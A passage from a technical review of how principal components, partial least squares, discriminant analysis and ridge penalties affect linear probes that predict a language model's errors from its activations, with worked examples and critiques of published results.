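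The proof compares the methods one component at a time. For any ridge penalty λ, the matching probe keeps the components with variance at least λ/n. Ridge keeps at least half of the least-squares weight on exactly these components.

- On a kept component, ridge reduces the noise in the weight to no less than half its size, so its squared error from noise is at least a quarter of what least squares has. The component probe has at most four times as much, and it loses no signal.
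- On a discarded component, ridge removes more than half of the weight, so its squared loss of signal is more than a quarter of the total. The component probe loses all of the signal, which is less than four times as much, and it adds no noise.

Since the factor is at most four for every component, it is at most four for their sum.

Case B fits this result. The table gives the risk of both methods for 400 examples. The best possible score has a variance of 0.36 in these examples.

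| λ/n | Components kept | Risk of ridge | Risk of least squares on the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shared direction only | 0.299 | 0.362 |
| 0.02 | Shared direction only | 0.162 | 0.362 |
| 0.001 | Both | 0.006 | 0.003 |

When the component probe drops the useful direction, ridge has also shrunk that direction heavily, so both probes do badly. The matching component probe keeps both components if the penalty is small enough for ridge to do well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover comparisons between a well-tuned ridge probe and a component probe with k fixed at 1 or with enough components for 95% of the variance.

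Other conditions limit how well the theorem applies to error probes. It assumes that the expected target is a linear function of the activations and that the noise has the same variance for every example. It also measures risk at the training activations, but new activations may vary more along the quiet directions, especially when there are fewer examples than coordinates. The theorem concerns squared error, while an error probe mainly has to rank answers correctly.

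The last difference matters a great deal in case B. With λ/n at 0.1, the component probe's risk is only 1.2 times that of ridge, but on new data the component probe's score has a correlation of 0 with the target, compared with about 0.49 for the ridge score. Shrinking the useful direction greatly increases ridge's squared error but harms its ranking much less, so a bound on squared error gives no similar guarantee for AUC.

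### Measurements with correctness labels

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* provides the most direct measurement for a model's own errors. For each layer, the paper reduces 4,096 activation coordinates to between 1 and 100 principal components and fits ridge probes to predict residual correctness, the gap between an answer option's ideal probability and the probability the model gave it. It then uses cross-validation to measure R², the share of the variance in residual correctness that the predictions explain.

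R² rises gradually with the number of components at every depth and has not levelled off at 100 components. The highest values, 0.06 to 0.07, occur in the last ten layers. In the first five layers, three components hold more than 90% of the activation variance, but adding more still improves the predictions. Keeping only enough components to reach 90% of the variance would therefore discard most of the useful ones.

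CORAL takes this as a reason to use the full activation. The results show that the information isn't confined to a few leading components, but not how much the remaining 3,996 would add. Another experiment in the paper hints that 100 components miss something. It fits a nonlinear probe to each of the 960 attention heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the parallel units that make up the attention part of its layers. Each head outputs only 128 numbers, and the best probe has an R² of 0.085. This comparison is rough because it picks the best of 960 probes and reads a different token position.

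The best number of components also depends on the number of labels. CORAL trains on at least 8,000 questions, so fitting 100 weights adds little noise. But suppose there were only 400 labeled answers, and that 100 components would explain 7% of the target's variance with unlimited data. Least squares would then add noise with a variance of about 0.93 × 100/400 = 0.23 to a score whose useful part has a variance of 0.07. This would lower the correlation with the target from 0.26 to about 0.13. Using fewer components could easily do better, even though they would contain less information.

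Kazei gives 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B (d = 2,048), records the activations at the last prompt token, and sorts the answers into 235 correct, 147 refusals and 402 wrong. The main probes use 16 principal components of the standardised activations. When Kazei varies this number from 4 to 64, the accuracy at the best layer varies by at most 5 percentage points for each target.

That range is wide compared with the probe's advantage over a classifier that uses only properties of the question, including a human label for its expected difficulty. For correct against incorrect answers, the 16-component probe reaches 82.4% and the question-only classifier reaches 80.0%. A change of up to 5 points could erase this 2.4-point advantage or triple it. The sweep also stops at 64 components, so it can't show whether the full activation would do better.

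Refusals are much easier to find in the leading components. A two-component probe separates refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the 16-component probe and 73.2% for always guessing "wrong". By the last layer, refusals form a visible cluster along the first two components. This is plausible because the model is about to begin most of them with the same few words, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Wrong answers have no common opening, so a good result for refusals is weak evidence of how many components are needed to predict errors.

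The same experiment shows that a probe can have access to a direction's information even when most of that direction lies outside the kept components. A sparse autoencoder trained on this model family has a feature for the refusal opening. The 16 components cover at most 14% of this feature's squared length, and covering half takes about 60 components. The feature alone separates refusals from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.895. The probe reaches 0.944, and adding the feature to it doesn't change that. Truncation can therefore lose less information than the low coverage suggests, because the kept directions may contain the same information as the discarded ones.

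*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* keeps more components but a smaller share of the variance. The study inserts a mistake into a correct chain of reasoning by Gemma 2 9B and predicts whether the model will ignore it, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. At layer 22, the study's 128 components account for 52.7% of the variance in the 10,752 features. A linear probe on these components predicts, with an AUC of 0.78, whether the model will follow the mistake.

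Useful predictions evidently don't require most of the variance, but the paper doesn't vary the number of components, so including the other 47.3% might have improved the result. The labels also describe how a model handles a mistake someone else inserted, not whether its own answer is wrong.

### Why truncation hardly affects a difference of means

Truncation has the smallest effect in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, which tests whether probes can tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones. Reducing the full activation to 64 components changes the AUC by less than one percentage point across models and layers. However, the paper makes this comparison only for the difference-of-means probe, which weights each component by the distance between the two class means along it.

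A difference-of-means probe gives little weight to low-variance components, whether or not they are informative. Suppose two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 within each class, and the class means are one standard deviation apart along both, so each component separates the classes equally well. The probe's weights are the differences between the means, 10 and 0.1. A probe that also divides by the variance, as least squares does, has weights of 10/100 = 0.1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10.

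The difference between the classes' average scores is the sum, over all components, of each component's weight times the difference between its class means. If the components are normally distributed, this gives the following results.

| | Difference of means | Weights divided by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the large component | 100 | 1 |
| Contribution of the small component | 0.01 | 1 |
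| AUC with both components | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| AUC with the large component only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Truncation leaves the difference-of-means probe unchanged because that probe already put no weight on the small component, but the fitted probe loses half of its evidence. Kazei finds the same contrast in real activations. When separating refusals from wrong answers, the difference of means has 96% of its length in the plane of the first two components, compared with 47% for the fitted probe.

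*Rhetorical Questions* nevertheless uses its result to justify 64 components for logistic and support vector probes too. It adds that the 64th component explains less than 1% of the variance and that later ones explain even less. But many such components can together explain much of the variance. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the discarded components explain only about 0.03% each on average, but nearly half of the variance in total.

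The result is even harder to apply to error labels. Whether a question is rhetorical is a property of the text, and the question's wording and context may affect many high-variance directions. CORAL's gradual rise suggests that information about errors extends well beyond the leading components. A fair test would train tuned logistic probes on 64 components and on the full activation, with the model's own errors as labels, and compare the results.

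### Massive activations and the first component

Massive activations, the extremely large values described earlier, can dominate the first component even if they occur at very few tokens. Suppose an activation has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, except that one of them jumps to 3,000 at one token in every hundred. The jumps give that coordinate a variance of about 89,000, while the other coordinates have a combined variance of 4,095. The first component then points along this coordinate and accounts for about 96% of the total variance.

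Real models behave much like this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that the first principal component accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces this component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token, so extreme values must also occur at later tokens. In tests on published autoencoders for Qwen models, the published error ratios imply that removing the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms reduced the first component's share from about 99% to about 3%.

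The effect of extreme values on an error probe depends on which tokens' activations it uses. Subtracting the mean removes an extreme value that is the same in every example, but one that appears in only some examples can dominate the first component. If activations are averaged over a whole text, the first component may largely measure length, because a value of 3,000 at the first token adds 30 to the average of a 100-token text and 15 to that of a 200-token text. Such a component may look useful because length can itself predict errors.

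Massive activations also make explained variance misleading as a measure of how much a smaller representation preserves. The paper's sparse autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B reproduce 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component. With all tokens included, a single component would be enough to keep 95% of the variance in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Standardising reduces the dominance of an extreme coordinate but can hide its ordinary variation. In the example above, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 300, so dividing by it shrinks normal fluctuations from 1 to about 0.003. If extreme values occur at the probe's position, it may be better to remove the first component, decompose what is left and use the removed component as a separate probe feature. *Massive Activations* uses this approach for autoencoders, but the effect on error probes is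 unknown.

### Choosing the number of components

No rule based only on explained variance can reliably choose k, the number of components to keep. The activations in cases A and B have exactly the same variances and correlations, so any such rule keeps the same number of components in both. But one component is ideal in case A and useless in case B, and the two cases can be distinguished only by their labels.

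A researcher can use validation to choose k, the number of components to keep. Within each training fold, the researcher computes the components once, fits probes on the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and scores each probe on the validation answers by log loss or AUC. Trying many values of k takes little extra computation because the first eight components include the first four. The researcher then recomputes the components on all the training data, fits a final probe on the first k, and scores it once on the test set.

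The number of components worth keeping depends on the number of labels. With 400 labeled answers and an unexplained variance of 0.64, each extra weight adds about 0.64/400 = 0.0016 to the variance of the score. A component therefore reduces squared error only if its squared correlation with the label is above 0.0016, which means a correlation above 0.04. But components are added in order of variance, so a useful one may come after many useless ones. If a component with a correlation of 0.2 comes after 50 useless ones, including them all adds about 0.08 to the variance of the score but reduces the squared error by only 0.04.

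Validation scores are noisy, so small differences between values of k may be due to chance. A common remedy is to choose the smallest k whose average score is within one standard error of the best. Another is to keep many components and add a ridge penalty, choosing both k and the penalty by validation. The candidates should include the full activation with its own tuned penalty, to test whether truncating helps at all.

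## Supervised projections: partial least squares, discriminant analysis and class means

Principal components don't use the labels, so they can't distinguish case A of the two-coordinate example from case B. Partial least squares (PLS), linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and the difference of means all use the labels to choose directions. When the label is binary (right or wrong), they differ mainly in how much they correct for the covariance of the activations.

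### Partial least squares step by step

PLS builds its components one at a time. The researcher first centres the activations and the labels, and usually standardises the activations too.

1. Compute the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and scale the list of covariances to length 1. This is the weight vector.
2. Take the dot product of each activation with the weight vector, which gives one score per answer.
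3. Predict the label from the score by least squares, and subtract the prediction from the label.
4. Predict every coordinate from the score in the same way, and subtract those predictions too. This step is called deflation.
5. Repeat with what is left, until there are k scores per answer.

The direction in step 1 has the highest covariance with the label of any direction of length 1. Deflation makes each new score uncorrelated with the earlier ones in the training sample. The researcher then fits a probe to the k scores. Every score is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so the finished probe again has one weight per coordinate.

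Because step 1 uses the labels, the researcher must run the whole procedure inside each training fold. Suppose there are 400 answers and 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, all unrelated to errors. If the researcher computes the first component from all 400 answers before splitting them, its score will have a correlation of about 0.95 with the labels in both the training and test sets, so a useless probe will look almost perfect. Cho and colleagues, who provide the main PLS results on correctness, avoid this by fitting the standardisation and PLS on the training folds only.

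### The first component and the difference of means

For a binary label, the first PLS weight vector points from one class mean to the other. Let p be the share of wrong answers. For any coordinate,

covariance with the label = p(1 − p) × (mean for wrong answers − mean for right answers)

For example, if a coordinate averages 1.4 for wrong answers and 0.9 for right ones, and 20% of the answers are wrong, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every coordinate, so it changes the length of the vector but not its direction.

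Ridge regression with a very large penalty also gives this direction, because its weights become proportional to the covariances. The three methods therefore rank answers identically if they use the same scaling.

Published results are consistent with this. Cho and colleagues report AUCs on TruthfulQA for nine models, using a difference-of-means rule in one appendix and a single PLS component in another. The two AUCs match to three decimals for every model, ranging from 0.719 for GPT-2 to 0.910 for Llama-3.2-3B.

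However, scaling can matter a great deal. The second appendix also gives GPT-2 a difference-of-means AUC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. This figure comes from activations in their original units, while the 0.719 comes from standardised ones, and the caption attributes the gap to scaling. For the four other models with both figures, standardising adds only 0.006 to 0.017. GPT-2 is probably the exception because its probe uses the final layer, where Quemy found that two principal components hold 90% of the variance. In original units, a small chance difference between the classes along such a component can outweigh all the other coordinates.

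### Why one component still favours high variance

A direction with high variance can have a high covariance with the target even if their correlation is weak. In case B, only the difference between the two coordinates predicts the target, and its covariance with the target is 0.06. The shared direction has a variance of 1.99, compared with 0.01 for the difference, so in a sample of 400 its covariance with the target is typically about 0.056 by chance.

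PLS therefore gives the two directions nearly equal weight. But the shared direction varies 14 times as much, so it dominates the score.

| PLS components | Weight on the shared direction | Weight on the difference | Correlation with the target on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

The second component fixes the problem because deflation removes most of the shared variation, so the difference stands out in what is left. Since there are only two coordinates, PLS with two components gives the least-squares solution.

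With unlimited data, one component would be enough, because the shared direction's covariance would be exactly zero. But one component would need about 70,000 examples to reach a correlation of even 0.42. Using labels therefore reduces the preference for high variance without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on the number of labels.

Case B also shows that the number of components PLS needs can differ from the number of directions that contain the signal. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, give an example where the two numbers differ even with unlimited data. Two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the target is the first coordinate plus noise. The signal is a single direction, but the coordinates' covariances with the target are 1 and 0.5, so the first weight vector points partly along the second coordinate.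 The resulting score correlates with the signal at 0.94, and PLS needs a second component to recover the rest.

The number of components needed depends on the covariance of the activations. If every direction had the same variance, one component would recover any linear signal, given enough data. Unequal variances usually require more components.

### Linear discriminant analysis

LDA looks for the direction along which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For two classes, the solution is

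w = (within-class covariance)⁻¹ × (difference of means)

Two classes give only one direction because their two means determine one line. In general, LDA gives at most C − 1 directions for C classes.

The inverse covariance in LDA corrects for unrelated features that overlap with the difference between the classes. Marks and Tegmark discuss this problem for true and false statements. Suppose truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along the direction (1, 0), and an unrelated feature moves it along (0.6, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 2. The difference of means points along (1, 0), where the unrelated feature adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the AUC is 0.88. LDA points close to (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the unrelated feature, and separates the classes almost perfectly.

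In this example, LDA's direction is better for detecting truth but worse for describing its representation, because it is 37 degrees away from the direction that represents truth. Marks and Tegmark use the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements. This restriction is sensible because the correction relies on the unrelated feature behaving as it did in training. They report that these probes classify statements about as accurately as logistic regression does.

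LDA is closely related to least squares. Regressing a binary label on the activations gives the LDA direction, provided the covariance has an inverse. Adding a ridge penalty is equivalent to LDA with shrinkage, which replaces the within-class covariance with

(1 − α) × within-class covariance + α × average variance × identity matrix

The identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a larger α reduces the estimated correlations between activations. Ridge, PLS and LDA with shrinkage can therefore all be adjusted to move from the difference of means to ordinary LDA, but they give different directions in between.

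| Method | Setting that gives the difference of means | Setting that gives ordinary LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on the labels | Very large λ | λ = 0 |
| PLS | One component | All components |
| LDA with shrinkage | α = 1 | α = 0 |

### Why ordinary LDA does badly with few labels

The covariance matrix of d coordinates has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 295,000 for GPT-2. Inverting a poor estimate of it gives large, unstable weights to low-variance directions, as in least squares. Cho and colleagues report the following AUCs on TruthfulQA.

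| Model | d | LDA | One PLS component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.549 | 0.719 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0.583 | 0.736 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.730 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.765 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.734 | 0.808 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.805 | 0.871 |

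The paper attributes LDA's lower scores to its restriction to a single direction and its sensitivity to differences between the covariances of the two classes. But one PLS component is also a single direction, and it scores at least as well on every model. Covariance differences are unlikely to be the main cause, because LDA reaches an AUC of 0.913, level with the other linear rules, when applied to eight PLS components of Qwen2-7B instead of all 3,584 coordinates. Allowing each class its own covariance raises this only to 0.921.

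A better explanation is that LDA had too few examples to estimate the full covariance. The paper uses 640 to 1,280 answers per dataset, so a training fold contains roughly 500 to 1,000. Least squares has its highest error on new data when the number of coordinates is close to the number of training examples. The error falls again when there are many more coordinates than examples, provided the solution is the one with the smallest weights that fit the training data. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. GPT-2's 768 coordinates fall inside the range of training sizes, and the gap between LDA and PLS mostly narrows as the models get wider, from 0.170 for GPT-2 to 0.066 for Mistral-7B.

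LDA with shrinkage would test this explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report it. The comparison shows that unregularised LDA is a poor choice for a dataset of this size, but not that LDA's objective is worse than PLS's.

LDA can work well with plenty of labels. In *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, Kumar, Karhana and colleagues (2026) applied it to the activations of six image networks. On two datasets with 100 and 200 broad classes, LDA followed by logistic regression beat logistic regression on the full activation in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 4.5 percentage points. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the full activation gave better results than the reduction methods for all six networks, by 1.2 to 7.1 points.

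Kumar and colleagues conclude that LDA discards the subtle details that distinguish similar species. But the bird dataset has only about 30 training images per species, compared with 500 per class in the other two, so poor covariance estimates may partly explain the result. The logistic regression used the same settings throughout, and tuning its penalty might have reduced LDA's advantage on the broad classes. An error probe with a few hundred labels is closer to the bird dataset in how little training data it has, and LDA leaves it with one direction instead of 99 or 199.

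### The rise and fall over PLS components

Cho and colleagues varied the number of PLS components from 1 to 32 for 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, again with grouped cross-validation on TruthfulQA. These are the AUCs for six of the models.

| Model | 1 | 3 | 8 | 32 | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 8 |
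| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

Every model does best with 2 to 8 components and worse with 32. The first component alone comes within 0.07 of the best AUC in every case.

The paper concludes that the correctness signal has 2 to 8 dimensions. It argues that if correctness were spread across many directions, adding components would do no harm. The extra components must therefore contain variation unrelated to correctness, and fitting the probe to them wastes the limited labels.

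The second half of this argument is sound, but it describes overfitting, which can occur with a signal of any dimension. PLS chooses each component for its covariance with the training labels, and after the first few, much of the remaining covariance may be due to chance. Adding components also moves the probe towards the least-squares solution. In a simulation by Lenartowicz and Plisiecki with 4,000 examples and 300 coordinates, the cosine between the PLS and least-squares weights rose from about 0.69 with one component to at least 0.98 with ten. The scores of 0.621 for GPT-2 with 32 components and 0.549 for LDA are therefore best understood as two stages of the same progression towards an unregularised fit.

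A one-dimensional signal can produce the same fall. Suppose the data have 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within each class, and the class means differ along one direction by enough for an AUC of 0.80. With 1,024 training answers, half of them wrong, standard formulas give an AUC of about 0.68 for the first PLS component and about 0.59 for LDA, which PLS converges to as components are added.

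PLS gives the same result whether this signal is in one coordinate or spread equally over all 768, because rotating the axes turns one case into the other and doesn't affect PLS. A falling curve therefore can't show that the signal is confined to a few directions.

A logistic probe on five PLS scores still uses one direction, as any linear rule for a binary label does. Adding components changes that direction, so the number of components at the peak is not the number of directions the probe uses. Only a nonlinear rule could use several directions separately, and such rules gained little in these experiments.

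The best number of components also varies between sweeps and datasets. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the main sweep peaks at 5 components with an AUC of 0.896. A second sweep in an appendix, with a slightly different procedure, peaks at 12 components with an AUC of 0.929, though the paper notes that the difference between 8 and 12 components in that sweep is smaller than the noise. On three other datasets, the AUC peaks at 2, 3 and 5 components, and the first component alone comes within 0.015 of the peak.

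Repeating the sweep with different numbers of labels would be more informative. The best number of components should tend to rise as labels are added if overfitting causes the fall, but should level off if correctness occupies a fixed number of PLS components.

### Why principal components give a slower rise

CORAL found that predictions of correctness kept improving up to 100 principal components. This is compatible with a peak at 2 to 8 PLS components, because a single direction can be spread over many principal components. Suppose the 100 weak features in the earlier example, each with a correlation of 0.06 with the label, are principal components with equal variance. With unlimited data, each method explains the following share of the label's variance.

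| Components kept | Principal components | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 36% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 36% |
| 50 | 18% | 36% |
| 100 | 36% | 36% |

PLS needs only one component because that component can combine all 100 principal components. The slow rise in CORAL and the early peak in PLS are both consistent with a single direction that combines many of them.

Two differences between the studies also matter. CORAL had many more training questions and used a ridge penalty, so it could fit more weights before noise became a problem. It also predicted residual correctness instead of a right-or-wrong label. Neither curve directly measures how many dimensions correctness has.

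### Two class centroids

The centroid rule of Cho and colleagues projects an answer's activation onto PLS components and compares its distances to the centroids (average activations) of right and wrong answers. With eight components, the rule's AUC was within 0.02 of that of a logistic probe on the same components for all nine models tested, and slightly higher for seven of them.

The paper says this is also true of all its other geometric rules, but its table doesn't support that. One of these rules measures the distance to the nearest convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points of a class. It scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower than the logistic probe on every model.

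The centroid rule has a flat boundary halfway between the centroids, but its score isn't exactly linear because it depends on the difference between two distances. Two answers at the same position along the line joining the centroids can get different scores if one lies further from that line.

On average, eight PLS components with the centroid rule gave an AUC 0.057 higher than the difference of means on all coordinates. Cho and colleagues take the small size of this gain as evidence that the classes differ mainly by a shift in their means, and add that "methods that model covariance buy nothing".

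That conclusion applies only after the projection. The difference of means is the first PLS component, so the comparison is between one PLS component and eight, and the later components depend on the covariance of the activations. The difference of means already lies inside the PLS subspace, so an orthogonal projection onto that subspace would leave it unchanged and would not help. Most of the improvement must therefore come from deflation, which makes the scores uncorrelated. This means PLS makes part of the covariance correction before the centroid rule is applied.

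These results also concern answers that the benchmark supplied. In one test on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the centroid rule for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model chose itself. The second score is more relevant to predicting a model's own errors, but it is based on only 199 answers.

### Does the projection beat a penalised probe?

The paper's tables conflict on whether a few PLS components contain all the useful information. In the main results, a ridge-penalised logistic probe on the full activation scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the best PLS result for 9 of the 11 models. The full probe scores 0.80 on GPT-2, compared with 0.758 for PLS, and 0.93 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.861. If a few components contained all the useful information, the full probe shouldn't have this advantage.

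An appendix gives the opposite result, with the centroid rule on eight PLS components beating a "linear probe" on eight of nine models and an average gain of 0.015 across all nine. But this linear probe scores only 0.754 on GPT-2, compared with 0.80 in the main results. The appendix doesn't state which features the probe uses. The probe's scores are closer to those of probes on eight PLS components than to those of the full-activation probe, so the table may not compare the projection with the full activation.

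Even with the number of PLS components fixed at eight, the paper's AUCs for GPT-2 Medium on TruthfulQA vary between tables, from 0.709 to 0.787. That range is wider than the average gain of 0.057 it reports for PLS. Differences in layer, sample or software settings may explain the variation, but readers can't trust small differences between methods across these tables.

The paper also states that PLS beats unsupervised reduction on all 11 models, but it gives no AUC for principal components, so whether PLS predicts errors better than they do remains untested in this study. Of the two appendices it cites, one compares PLS with LDA and the difference of means on nine models, and the other offers an explanation without figures. The paper does score other label-free methods, but none of them fits a probe to the leading principal components. Simple measures, such as the length of the activation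 or an estimate of the activations' local dimension, scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction in pairs of opposing answers, scored between 0.54 and 0.85 on four models.

A fair comparison would use the same folds and layer for three probes: one on PLS components, one on principal components, and one on the full activation. The researcher would choose the number of components and the ridge penalty inside each training fold.

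### Direct comparisons on other targets

Studies of other targets compare label-guided and label-free reduction directly. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B about six numeric properties, such as birth years and populations. For each property, they recorded 1,000 activations and the model's numeric answers, then predicted the answers from the activations with PLS and with principal component regression.

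PLS needed far fewer components, and seven were enough to explain 91% of the variance in birth years. Across the models and properties tested, two to six components were generally enough to reach 95% of the best score. When trained on shuffled labels, PLS made no useful predictions, which suggests that it wasn't just fitting noise.

This fits with Emneby and colleagues, who found signs of birth year in roughly a hundred principal components of the related Llama-2-7B. A quantity can be spread over many principal components and still be predicted from only a few PLS components. As with correctness, a linear prediction of a single number uses one direction, so the number of components doesn't measure the dimension of the property.

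Labels made no difference in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024). They gave models lists such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and predicted a box's place in the list from its activation. The first principal component and the first PLS component each contained almost all of this information. The sentences all followed the same template, so place in the list was probably one of the main sources of variation in the activations. This resembles case A, where the direction with the most variance is also the useful one.

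In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used reduced-rank regression instead of PLS to predict, from language model activations, the brain responses of people listening to speech or watching a film. This method fits a ridge regression from the activations to all the brain signals, finds the few patterns that account for most of the predictions, and keeps the activation directions that produce those patterns. Nearly full accuracy required tens of these directions, with an average of 20 in a dataset recorded during a podcast, but generally hundreds of principal components.

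The number of directions matters more here than for an error probe. The podcast dataset alone has 1,330 electrodes, and different electrodes can depend on different directions. Reduced-rank regression can keep at most one direction when it predicts a single right-or-wrong label.

| Target | Label-guided reduction | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric properties | 2 to 6 components for 95% of the best score | Many more |
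| Place in a list | 1 component | 1 component |
| Brain responses | Tens of directions | Hundreds |

Labels therefore help most when the target isn't among the main sources of variation in the activations. CORAL's slow rise suggests that errors aren't among them either. However, 1,000 exact numbers give PLS more information than 1,000 right-or-wrong labels, so using labels may help less for error probes.

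### Choosing the number of PLS components

A researcher can choose the number of PLS components by validation, as with principal components. The search should start at one component, which corresponds to the difference of class means, because this takes little compute and often performs almost as well as the best choice.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki add significance tests for PLS components. To test a component, they split the data in half many times, fit the component on one half, and measure the correlation between its predictions and the labels on the other half. They then transform these correlations to make them closer to normally distributed, average them, and correct for the overlap between the splits. If the component predicts better than chance, they remove it and test the next one, stopping at the first that fails.

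The quick version of the test requires at least 25 examples. It also requires that the first principal component of the standardised data hold no more than a third of the variance, which may not be true of some language model activations. For other data, a slower version shuffles the labels and repeats the calculation. It is exact for the first component if the examples are independent. Several answers to the same question are not independent, so the researcher would have to adapt the splitting and shuffling to keep them together. The paper didn't test either version on probes of language model activations.

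A statistically significant component may still add very little. When PLS was used to predict how pleasant people find English words, the third and fourth components were both highly significant, but together they raised the explained variance only from 60.1% to 62.5%. The significance test shows whether a component adds anything to the earlier ones, not how many dimensions the signal has. For an error probe, improvement on validation answers is therefore the better guide to whether to keep an extra component.

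## How stable the probes are across samples, datasets and models

Researchers may call a probe stable because its accuracy or its direction barely changes when they fit it to another sample of answers, or because it keeps working on other kinds of questions. A probe can have one of these properties without the others. When activations are redundant, the accuracy is often stable but the direction isn't.

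### Accuracy, direction and transfer

Each property needs its own measurement.

| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Stable accuracy | Standard deviation of the AUC over test folds or repeated samples |
| Stable direction | Cosine between weight vectors fitted to separate samples |
| Transfer | AUC on a dataset that played no part in training |

The cosine is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

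In case A of the two-coordinate example, where only the shared direction predicts the target, two samples might give least-squares weights of (0.58, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.58). These directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.07, but the two probes' scores on new activations have a correlation of 0.99. This is because the scores differ only by a multiple of x₁ − x₂, which hardly varies.

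If the activations were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the correlation between two probes' scores would equal the cosine between their directions. When the activations are correlated or have unequal variances, two probes with a low cosine can still give similar scores. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things, unless their scores on the same answers also disagree.

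A direction can be stable across samples and still predict the target poorly. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which two samples produce chance errors of typical size but opposite sign. In case B, only the difference between x₁ and x₂ predicts the target.

| Method | Case A: cosine | Case A: correlation with target | Case B: cosine | Case B: correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
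| Least squares | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| One principal component | 1.00 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0 |
| One PLS component | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In case B, ridge regression finds almost the same direction each time but predicts worse than least squares. The probe on one principal component reverses direction because the sign of its only weight is random.

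Cosines between the directions from five-fold cross-validation make the probe look more stable than it is, because any two training sets share three quarters of their answers. A better method is to split the questions into two halves, fit a probe to each, compare the two directions, and repeat with other splits.

### The spread across folds

Cho and colleagues report the standard deviation of the AUC over five folds for each number of PLS components. For GPT-2, it grows from 0.003 with one component to 0.048 with 16, then falls to 0.034 with 32. GPT-2 is an extreme case, as the average standard deviation over all 11 models only roughly doubles, from 0.016 with one component to 0.034 with 32. Cho and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign that later components add estimation noise instead of signal.

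That is plausible, but the spread across folds also depends on which answers happen to be in each test fold. With 32 components, GPT-2's AUC is 0.62. If a fold has 256 independent answers, half of them right, chance variation in which answers are sampled would alone give this AUC a standard deviation of about 0.035, which is as large as the measured spread.

With one component, the same calculation gives about 0.03, ten times the reported 0.003. The reported figure could be lower partly because pairing right and wrong answers to the same question removes some of this random variation, and because five folds can agree by chance. Even so, 0.003 is too small to be good evidence that GPT-2's first component is exceptionally stable. A cleaner test would fit probes to different training samples and score them all on the same test answers.

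### How many labels a probe needs

Cho and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the number of labels. Using Qwen2-7B, they fitted eight PLS components to small balanced samples of TruthfulQA answers, then applied either the centroid rule or a logistic probe.

| Labels | Centroid rule | Logistic probe | Spread of the centroid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.020 |
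| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.004 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 100 labels. The probe uses eight components, but ten activations vary along at most nine directions, so fewer components might work better when there are only 10 labels.

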